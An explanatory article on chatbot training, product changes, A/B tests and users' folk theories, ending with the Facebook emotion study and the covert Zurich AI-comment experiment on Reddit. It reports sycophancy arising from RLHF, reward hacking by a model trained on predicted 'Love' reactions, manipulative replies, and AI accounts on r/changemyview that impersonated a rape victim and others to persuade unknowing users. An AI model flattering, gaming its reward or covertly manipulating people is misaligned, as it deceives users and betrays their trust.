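# How users' beliefs about chatbot training shape delusion and distrust

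## How chatbots are trained, tested and changed

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies build these models in stages, often change the products around them, and test some of the changes on part of the public first. Users can see very little of this work from the chat window, so they come up with their own explanations of why a chatbot answers as it does, why its answers seemed different last week, and what happens to what they type. Some of these explanations are wrong, some turn out to be right, and a few have become part of conspiracy beliefs or delusions.

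### Four kinds of belief

A folk theory is a person's informal explanation of how a system works. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes how someone explains something, not who they are, since researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. A folk theory can be correct, and even mistaken ones usually start from something true. For instance, people who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" are right about how its training begins but wrong about the finished product.

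Distrust is the expectation that a company will not do what it says, or will not act in its users' interest. It can be justified, and people can distrust a company without having a theory about its methods. A conspiracy belief is the belief that a group is secretly acting together to do harm. Someone who holds one may still be open to evidence. A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence.

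Suppose that ChatGPT's answers seem worse to four people than they did a week ago. The first thinks the model has picked up mistakes from other users. This is a folk theory, which facts about training can confirm or refute. The second has no explanation but distrusts the company and does not believe its claim that it changed nothing. The third holds a conspiracy belief that the company's managers have secretly agreed with officials to keep the public ignorant, but might drop it after learning how the change came about. Only the fourth has a delusion. She is certain that engineers altered the model to send her a message, and she treats all evidence against this as part of the message.

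By the same test, thinking that an AI system might be conscious is not a delusion. Lin holds that current models have neither consciousness nor human-like understanding, but this is disputed, and a person who leans the other way can have reasons for her view and can revise it. A belief that no evidence could change would suggest a delusion.

### Pre-training and human feedback

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, and its output is close to random when training starts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in passages from a very large collection of documents. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". After the model has trained on enough text, "right",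 "around" and "back" all become likely predictions. Because several continuations are plausible, the product picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

OpenAI draws its training text from the public internet, partners, and its own users, trainers and researchers. It says that its models keep no copies of this text. That is a fair description for most of the text, but not all, since training leaves behind a changed set of numbers, yet models can still reproduce snippets, especially boilerplate and famous passages, as Lin notes.

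A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers next train it on example answers, a step OpenAI describes as "supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the model towards answers that people rate more highly.

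In the standard version, a rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, *r*. To build it they typically take a pre-trained language model, remove the part that outputs words and attach one that outputs a number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the raters' choices:

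$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. A score therefore doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale.

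The reward model is trained to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scored one point lower, so reducing it brings the scores closer to the raters' choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

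The formula has no term for truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater working under time pressure may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The reward model will then learn to give confident answers higher scores. This is one way a model can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists experts, other AI systems and automatic checkers of finished tasks as sources of labels besides paid raters.

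Ordinary users' clicks can also enter training at this point. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction on a message, and the prediction was used as part of the reward for a chatbot. OpenAI added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its GPT-4o model in the spring of 2025, according to a company account quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In both cases, the clicks had an effect only because developers collected them and ran more training.

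Fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and pre-training already carries over the slant and gaps of its documents. For these reasons, Lin counts the common picture of RLHF as a muzzle on a neutral or honest model among the misconceptions. Some chatbots do also have separate filters. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, trained some political censorship into the weights, and filters in the official app also interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. Independent groups have since retrained the model to refuse fewer political questions while keeping most of its reasoning ability, but the retrained versions are no more the "real" model than the original, since they are also products of training.

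### What happens to one correction

A user asks ChatGPT for the date of a treaty, gets a wrong one and types "no, that is wrong".

Her message first joins the current conversation. For every reply, the product assembles a text from the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any material it has looked up, and the model generates a continuation. That text now includes her correction, so the next answer will probably differ. The correction will keep affecting replies as long as it stays within the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process at once. Her message does not change the weights, because in Lin's account training has ended by the time a model goes into use. If the chatbot replies that it has learned from its mistake, that sentence is also generated text and is not evidence of learning.

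The company may also store the message. The chat normally stays in her history, and the product can carry details from it into later conversations. OpenAI allows authorised employees to look at users' content for certain purposes, including improving its models if the user hasn't opted out.

Any training on a conversation happens later. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a training setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off, with an exception for special-access programmes for sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI does not train on data from business and education accounts by default. It does not train on temporary chats either, although it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

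According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the entire conversation to training, even if the user has opted out. Someone who clicks thumbs-down to complain about a wrong date may also submit everything else she typed in that chat.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses personal chats to improve Claude if the user has chosen to allow it, and may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. It stores rated conversations for up to five years and promises not to use deleted conversations in future training.

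OpenAI writes that it "may" use content for training, so the user with the treaty cannot tell whether it used her correction. If it did, the correction was one example among a great many, and any effect would appear in a later model. Users who believe that a chatbot learns from what they tell it are therefore wrong about the current conversation, though they may be right about a future version.

### What a company can change without retraining

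A company can change how a chatbot behaves by giving it new weights or by altering the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. System prompts are easy to modify but influence a model's output less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model.

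The system prompt reaches the model through the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and conversation history. Changing the harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an existing model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Companies also adjust the settings a model runs under. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light levels because users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly lowered the Extended level, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that level on 4 February and published an explanation. For more than three weeks, users who suspected that Extended had become less thorough under the same name were right.

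Model routing sends a user's message to one of several models by an automatic rule. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand. The router therefore kept learning from users, but it learned where to send messages rather than facts about the subjects they discussed.

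By late 2026 ChatGPT let users make more of the choice of model from a menu, but when a paying user reaches a limit, the chat may still continue with another model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. According to an earlier version of the article, ChatGPT could also switch models automatically for safety. Routing can also depend on things unrelated to the question. GitHub considers the current health and availability of its systems when it automatically selects a model for its Copilot assistant.

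Memory consists of stored notes or past chats that the product adds to later conversations. It does not alter the model. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with notes that users mostly had to ask for. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful, and in 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts. Memory and training have separate switches, so a user who has turned training off may still see ChatGPT mention her dog by name a week later. This does not show that OpenAI trained on her chats.

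| Layer | What the company can change | What a ChatGPT user can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, rules, default personality | Style settings, and a release note for some changes; the January 2026 note did not give the prompt's wording |
| Harness | Tools, and the material that reaches the model | The tools and controls on the screen, but not the software behind them |
| Routing | Which model answers | The model menu, and the name of the active model on request (OpenAI's statement of October 2025); only a general description of the rule |
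| Memory | Which past material enters a new chat | A summary, and sources below some answers; either may be incomplete |

OpenAI itself describes the gaps in the last row. Its *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary can omit details and that the list of sources may not show every factor behind a response.

### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. If users picked their own version, the groups might differ in age, patience or purpose. Random assignment tends to make large groups similar in these ways, so a clear difference in the results most likely comes from the product. Each user ordinarily gets only one version, which isn't labeled.

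*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes the "Love" experiment, which used this procedure on a live chat service. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of three models: a baseline, a version trained with moderate weight on predicted Love reactions, and an "aggressive" version trained with more. Each model answered at least a million prompts. Users left Love reactions more often on models trained with more weight on the prediction, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive model also showed visible reward hacking, behaviour that raises the score without improving the answers.

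This kind of test measures whatever its designers decided to count. Neither a higher rate of Love reactions nor a count of people who return the next day would establish that the relationship advice was good. The same method can also serve an aim that users would probably endorse. In early A/B tests, OpenAI estimated from a random sample of answers that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. People can therefore infer little about a company's motives from the fact that it runs experiments unless they also know what the experiments measure.

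An A/B test compares versions of a chatbot that already exist, and the company then decides which one to give everybody. The test does not in itself retrain the chatbot. In a staged rollout, by contrast, the company has already decided on a new version and releases it to some accounts before others.

If two friends send ChatGPT the same question on the same evening and get noticeably different answers, they may be in different groups of a test. It is just as possible that an update has reached only one of them, that one has hit a usage limit and been switched to another model, or that the memory feature has added an old remark to one of the conversations. Answers also vary by chance. The friends can rule out memory by using temporary chats with personalisation turned off, and they can repeat the question a dozen times to see how much the answers vary anyway. Only the company's records can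 show whether either of them is in an experiment.

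## What people believe about how chatbots learn

Research on folk theories of software began with social media feeds. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared were hiding those posts from them. Later researchers studied users who suspected "shadowbanning", where a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people, and users who took a video in their feed as a message meant for them. Cohen et al. take from this literature the view that folk theories have effects whether or not they are correct, because people's ideas about an algorithm influence how it performs and what it does to them.

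After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers began asking chatbot users similar questions. In most of these studies, they interviewed about twenty people. Interviews with so few people can show which beliefs exist and the reasoning behind them, but not how common they are. A national poll gives some figures, though mainly on where people think chatbots' answers come from.

### Where the answers come from

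In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used the released data to examine what people understood. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% of respondents thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

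Respondents did a little better on how chatbots learn to write, with 39% choosing the most accurate answer, that chatbots "read huge amounts of text". A third of them thought that programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly right, because developers do train models on example answers after pre-training, but a model gets most of its command of language from pre-training itself.

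Using a chatbot seems to teach people little about how it answers questions. Among regular users, 27% picked word prediction and 44% picked the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. About half of users (49%) knew that chatbots make things up, compared with 52% of non-users, a gap too small to mean much given the poll's 3.2-point margin of error.

Because the question allowed only one answer, the 45% figure mixes people who had never heard of word prediction with people who were describing a search feature they had seen. By August 2025 ChatGPT and its main competitors could search the web, so someone who had watched a chatbot list its sources had a reason to choose the database. That option was still wrong, because the model writes new text even when it works from a page it has just retrieved.

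Researchers interviewed 19 people for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), nearly all of them ChatGPT users, and asked them to draw what happened to their messages. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which picks keywords out of the question, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. Four had hardly any theory, and one of them called the process a kind of magic. Six described a single trained model that produces its answer word by word. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did three participants who held one of the simpler views.

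Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up their answers will trust those answers too much. The poll did not test this, but interviews in early 2024 with 19 blind and visually impaired chatbot users offer some support. Most of them, including users of ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search, thought the tools pulled information from the internet or an enormous database. Several concluded that chatbots were best at plain factual questions. One woman reasoned that if ChatGPT did not know something, she would not find it anywhere.

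Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected 64 concept maps (diagrams of linked ideas) from undergraduates in a technology ethics course. They sorted the maps into five types, which presented generative AI in ways ranging from a technical process to an educational tool to a technology with consequences for society. Across the types, students named tools and applications but wrote little about how the technology works or when to use it. This may be partly because the assignment asked about their understanding of generative AI *use*, which a student could describe well without mentioning training.

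People also explain outputs by what the system wants or thinks. Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about pictures from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Participants gave a wide range of explanations and ascribed various "mental states" to the program. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the United States and India, who talked of chatbots that "think" and "read". CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* attributes this language to the lack of a clear vocabulary for anything else. Someone who says ChatGPT "thought" she lived in Leeds may hold no view about whether it thinks, so such language doesn't necessarily show a belief in machine minds.

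Experts have their own folk theories, and Lin sorts six of them by what each gets right and which distinction it blurs.

| Misconception | What is right about it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is just autocomplete | Pre-training consists of predicting the next word | Later training and tools change what the finished product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | A model learns which continuations are likely | Any one answer is a single draw, and prompts and settings affect how bland it is |
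| It just memorises its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Much of the output recombines what the model learned |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Using a model doesn't change its weights, but products may store notes | Weights, the current conversation and separate storage are three different places |
| RLHF is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | RLHF changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
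| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is a different matter from having beliefs and goals |

Lin drew the six from public and scientific debate rather than a survey, using academic publishers' AI policies as worked examples. They only partly match the poll, where the two most popular wrong answers were the database and the programmers' rules. None of the six is about rules, and the database comes up only indirectly, under memorisation. People who write about AI mostly argue over what follows from word prediction, but most of the American public does not know that chatbots work by predicting words.

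### Whether the chatbot learns from its users

Participants in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* were almost evenly split on how their messages affect the system. Eight thought that ChatGPT used their input to judge whether they were satisfied, and that over time it would produce more answers like the ones people had rated highly. Some pictured an index of old questions that would give the best-rated answer to the next person who asked something similar. The researchers note that this group's idea resembles RLHF, but it leaves out that the text of a conversation can enter training along with the feedback on it. One woman could not see how the zip code in her prompt could play any part in a future answer.

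Ten participants believed their messages were used to train the chatbot. Eight thought everyone's messages trained one shared model, which is how OpenAI's training works for users who have not opted out. The other two thought each user had their own model. One of these two did not want to share her ChatGPT account because she thought another person's questions might spoil the training. She was wrong about the training, but since ChatGPT added its memory feature, another person's questions can affect later answers through stored notes, without changing the model's weights.

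These beliefs affected what people typed. One woman hesitated to have ChatGPT review her short stories in case it used them as inspiration for somebody else. A man with an unpublished paper pasted in only one or a few sentences at a time so that ChatGPT could not remember the whole. This probably protected the paper less than he hoped, because the pieces all came from one account. Participants who saw their input only as a quality rating found it hard to imagine that a model could leak their text. Only three of the 19 participants mentioned, before the interviewers did, the risk that a model might memorise and repeat what users wrote. After the interviewers explained it, most of the others remained unconcerned, often because they did not think they had shared anything sensitive.

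Memory adds to the confusion because it looks like learning. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students in their early twenties, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means the product looks up stored text and adds it to the prompt.) The researchers found that these users thought about memory in four ways.

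Many participants thought that a chatbot remembers things only within one conversation, so they sensibly opened a new chat when an old one got stuck on a bad instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this belief a misconception, which is a little harsh, because it describes well what users experience when memory is switched off.

Others thought of memory as further training. One participant wondered whether the company relabelled past chats and put them into the model, and worried that this had been happening from the beginning. On this view, anything a person tells the chatbot may become a permanent part of a model that strangers use. The participant confused memory with training, though a company may well use the same chats for both.

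Some participants gave a third account, in which the software selects and summarises. One described the conversation's text as accumulating in front of each new question, which is close to how the context window works. Another imagined the software extracting important points and storing them separately, similar to how OpenAI has since described its own memory feature. Many participants said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

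A chatbot's interface can shape what people believe about how it learns. In the 2024 interviews with blind users, ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and downvoting an answer had no labels for a screen reader to announce, so many participants did not know they could rate answers. They gave feedback in the chat instead. One woman, tired of chatbots saying they were sorry she was blind, explained to them why they shouldn't, hoping this would change later answers. Because participants could reopen old conversations, they assumed the system would go back to them too. The woman's correction may have reached a training set if her account settings allowed it, but clicking the thumbs-down button, which a sighted user could find at once, would have been more direct.

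*Constraining Participation* (2024), based on a survey of ChatGPT users, suggests that the feedback features appeal more to people who use the product often and already know something about AI or data science. According to the paper, the design also encourages quick, individual, one-way ratings and gives users no way to discuss an answer together or change their feedback later. If the survey pattern holds for ChatGPT users in general, the people whose ratings shape later models are better informed than the average user, and the people whose beliefs most need correcting give less feedback.

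### Who reads the chats

Researchers have rarely asked people directly how they think chatbots learn, but the subject came up in interviews about privacy. Three of the 19 people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* were uneasy about OpenAI staff reviewing their conversations. One never typed her phone number or address, so that reviewers could not trace her. Another feared that an employee might steal his business idea, though nothing in the interviews suggests that this happened. They were right that employees can sometimes read chats, as OpenAI states.

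Other participants misunderstood what people do in the process. One man assumed that humans helped to produce the replies, as did the 6% in the Searchlight poll. One woman thought that reviewers marked old answers as good or bad and decided whether the system could use them again. People do compare and rate answers for RLHF, but their choices are used to train a model, and nobody approves replies for reuse.

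Fourteen of the 19 participants had not heard that they could opt out of training. Most liked the idea once they heard about it, including some who thought they had nothing to hide. Others had already resigned themselves to organizations having their data. Nine participants justified sharing personal details by saying that social media companies, governments or universities already had them.

*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines where people think their data go when a chatbot is connected to other services. Each of the 21 participants tried to book a New York hotel with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search, and with ChatGPT, which passed the request to the travel company Expedia. They then drew the path they thought their information had taken and explained it to the researchers. The drawings differed mainly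 in the role they gave the chatbot. Some participants, for example, saw it as a representation of its parent company, so they thought that telling Gemini something meant telling Google.

Participants drew simpler and more consistent pictures of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, although it involved two companies instead of one. People generally trust a company they deal with directly more than the outside firms it passes their data to. Wang and colleagues connect the trust to the simplicity of the picture. They may be right, but participants' existing opinions of Google could also explain the difference, since every participant saw the single-company arrangement only in a Google product. The bookings also used a shared account and invented personal details, so participants had nothing of their own at risk.

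Lin wants people to be more exact about where chatbot data are kept, and criticises the American Psychological Association for a policy warning that the organisation running a chatbot will likely have access to whatever an author enters. Lin argues that the warning lumps together model weights, the conversation, logs and databases, each with its own rules on access and retention. The distinction is fair, but the association's warning is true and probably enough for someone about to paste in a confidential manuscript.

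### Whether the company is testing or steering them

No published study seems to ask chatbot users directly what they believe about RLHF or A/B tests. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user research on even the feedback buttons as scarce, with one survey of ChatGPT's interface as a notable exception. Researchers have studied public attitudes to experiments on social media, but people's opinions of an experiment they have read about are a poor guide to whether they suspect they are in one. Evidence about chatbot users' beliefs therefore has to come from studies of related subjects.

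Apart from the eight interviewees who saw their input as a rating, the closest evidence on beliefs about RLHF comes from Reddit. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the r/ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to flattery and agreement, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. Some 54,000 people took part, many of them discussing sycophancy, which researchers trace in part to RLHF. Explanations that invoked RLHF made up about 0.05% of the discussion. The count relied on word lists and will have missed anyone who described the process in other terms, so it is better evidence about vocabulary than about understanding.

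ChatGPT often ended its answers by offering to do something more, and some users saw these offers as people-pleasing meant to keep them in the conversation. A company could well test such offers on some of its users and keep them because people stayed longer. The same wording could also appear because raters liked helpful-sounding endings, without anyone planning to hold users' attention.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this ambiguity by counting a reply as manipulative if it steers people towards beliefs or actions they might not otherwise have adopted, whether or not a developer intended it. The study's 34 participants read eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. They readily noticed false claims to authority, signs of a commercial agenda, prying questions and agreement without reasons. Flattery, politeness and length resemble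 ordinary chatbot behaviour, and participants were much worse at noticing them, particularly when they were concentrating on the task or doubted their own judgement. They probably noticed more than they would have in everyday use, because they had a neutral reply to compare with.

Some participants blamed the company and its developers for the manipulation, others blamed the model or the user, and many thought the responsibility was shared or unclear. Most resisted the manipulation when they saw it as deceptive. A smaller number accepted or even preferred it because the reply was comforting, convenient or fun.

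Suspicion of a hidden test closely resembles a much more common complaint, that a chatbot has got worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that this complaint has followed almost every widely used model, and that people often take it as evidence of a quiet change to the product. Sometimes they are right. The paper cites work by Chen and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 with its successor that June and found that the two handled several tasks differently. The paper also describes how the same impression could arise without any change, because each new model raises people's expectations and answers that used to satisfy them then disappoint. Users cannot tell from memory which has happened, and both may be true at once.

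When a company announces a new model, users can attribute their reactions to it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit discussions around major releases from several companies and found that people experienced them as changes to a familiar system, which affected trust, continuity and emotional attachment as well as capability. A user in an A/B test may experience the same change without an announcement, and if her friends are in the other group, they will tell her that nothing has changed.

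### How people arrive at their explanations

People base their beliefs about chatbots mostly on their own experience. For *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, researchers at Drexel University used computational models to classify more than 230,000 posts from 39 Reddit forums about AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31% of the posts expressed trust and 26% distrust, and personal experience was the most common reason for both. Posters talked far more about whether the tools were accurate and reliable than about transparency or the companies' integrity, although the researchers caution that Reddit may favour such remarks.

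Users can form a theory of how a chatbot learns after a single output or conversation. One woman in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* believed that ChatGPT had a separate model for each user because she had seen its answers improve a good deal over one conversation. The answers had improved because the model had more of her text to work from, and she mistook this for training. Another participant typed a classmate's name into GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, and saw it fill in the classmate's school ID. From then on he worried that ChatGPT might memorise his own details, which was a reasonable inference from one case. In the interviews with blind users, one woman concluded that ChatGPT's weight-loss plan might have come from a medical website because it told her to consult a doctor. This was weak evidence, since that advice is so common in health writing that a model could produce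 it without looking anything up.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople for *Into the black box* and found that participants built their theories about chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and drawing analogies to familiar objects. The term "machine learning" could mislead someone who has never heard of weights into thinking that a chatbot learns while they use it. Di Lodovico also found that people reasoned both inductively, from the images they got to a general rule, and deductively, from ideas they already had to an explanation of a particular image.

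Some users run small experiments. The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, framed one question in several ways to see whether ChatGPT would reverse its answer, or posed as another person. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. This is a decent test because the user already knew the ideas were weak. It shows that ChatGPT agreed too readily in those chats, but it can't show why.

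Comparisons from memory are less dependable. Another user recalled the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, but OpenAI withdrew an April update because it flattered people too much. The update may have reached this user late or not at all, or the user may have been remembering an earlier version.

Finally, people can ask a chatbot about itself, which Facebook users could not do with the news feed. One man in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* gave ChatGPT detailed medical results only after it had confirmed that it could explain them at length. He could check that claim by judging the explanation it gave. Chatbots answer questions about how their companies trained them or who reads their conversations just as fluently, but users usually have nothing to check those answers against. The interview studies provide little evidence about how often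 people rely on such answers.

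## Secret experiments that took place on Facebook and Reddit

Someone who suspects that a website is experimenting on her may well be right. Companies and researchers who run A/B tests on social media don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them about the test, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. Most of these tests compare small things, such as the wording of a message, and few outsiders hear of them. Two experiments that were more intrusive became public because the people who ran them wrote them up. In 2012 Facebook changed what its users saw, and from late 2024 a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit without telling the company or its users.

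### Facebook's emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether this would change the tone of their own posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results more than two years later. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock came from Cornell University.

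Facebook's News Feed already left out many posts, because people's friends wrote more than anyone could read. For the experiment, a program labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user opened her feed, each post of the chosen kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on her account number. A hidden post could appear the next time she looked, and it always stayed on the friend's own page.

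Seeing fewer posts might affect how people write, regardless of what the missing posts are about, so each half of the experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. For example, 46.8% of posts were positive, so a user who missed a tenth of those missed about 4.7% of all posts in her feed, and her counterpart in the control group missed 4.7% at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week.

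When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When Facebook hid negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these differences had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02. This measure divides the difference by the usual spread between people, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. The effect on how much people wrote was easier to see, with those who saw fewer positive posts writing 3.3% fewer words than their control group.

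Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they could add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That may be true of what people wrote, but it doesn't show that anyone felt noticeably worse, since people can match the tone of the posts around them without any change of mood. A user who concluded that Facebook had made her depressed that January would be going far beyond the evidence, but she would be right that the company had tried to influence her emotions without telling her.

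The paper addressed consent in one sentence. It said the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software did the counting and no researcher read the posts. Every user accepts that policy when opening an account, which the paper described as "constituting informed consent for this research". Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* quotes the clause critics found in the policy, which allowed Facebook to use people's data for "internal operations", including "testing, research and service improvement". In research ethics, informed consent means that people learn what a study involves and can refuse to take part. A general clause about using data provides neither that information nor that choice, and it covers analyzing what people wrote much better than changing what they read.

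Publication caused an uproar. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* reports that some scientists and ethicists called for the journal, *PNAS*, to retract the paper. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that the study had received no meaningful outside ethics review. Cornell's review board had treated the experiment as Facebook's internal research, which put it outside the university's rules.

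PNAS kept the paper but attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook had no legal obligation to follow the federal rules on human research. He added that the company may still have used practices "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" (quoted in Chow, *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study*).

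Users were very unlikely to notice the experiment while it ran, because a feed with hidden posts looked like any other. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014), a collection of documents about the experiment, lists several earlier Facebook studies, including one on voter turnout that involved 61 million people.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members according to Ho (2025), people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers answered such posts from accounts that passed for ordinary members, and every comment came from an AI model. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release, which contains 1,532 comments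 from 33 accounts.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For one group of comments, they used a version of GPT-4o with extra training on replies that had won deltas. For another group, a separate model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the reply could be tailored to them. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, and a model judged them in a tournament. The winning reply was posted on the forum after a random delay.

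Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no language model has. They can't tell which model wrote each comment, because the archive doesn't record it.

Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that, in a draft of the study, AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas. The researchers took the draft down, so outsiders have had little chance to check the figure. The figure also compares the best of sixteen AI attempts with whatever people happened to write. A delta records what someone was willing to concede in a thread, and the effect may have worn off by the following week.

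The researchers did not tell forum members about the experiment while it ran. They wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Some people therefore learned more than five months afterwards that they had been arguing with a machine. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the researchers' explanation, in which they said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but said they thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They wrote that telling people "would have rendered the study unfeasible".

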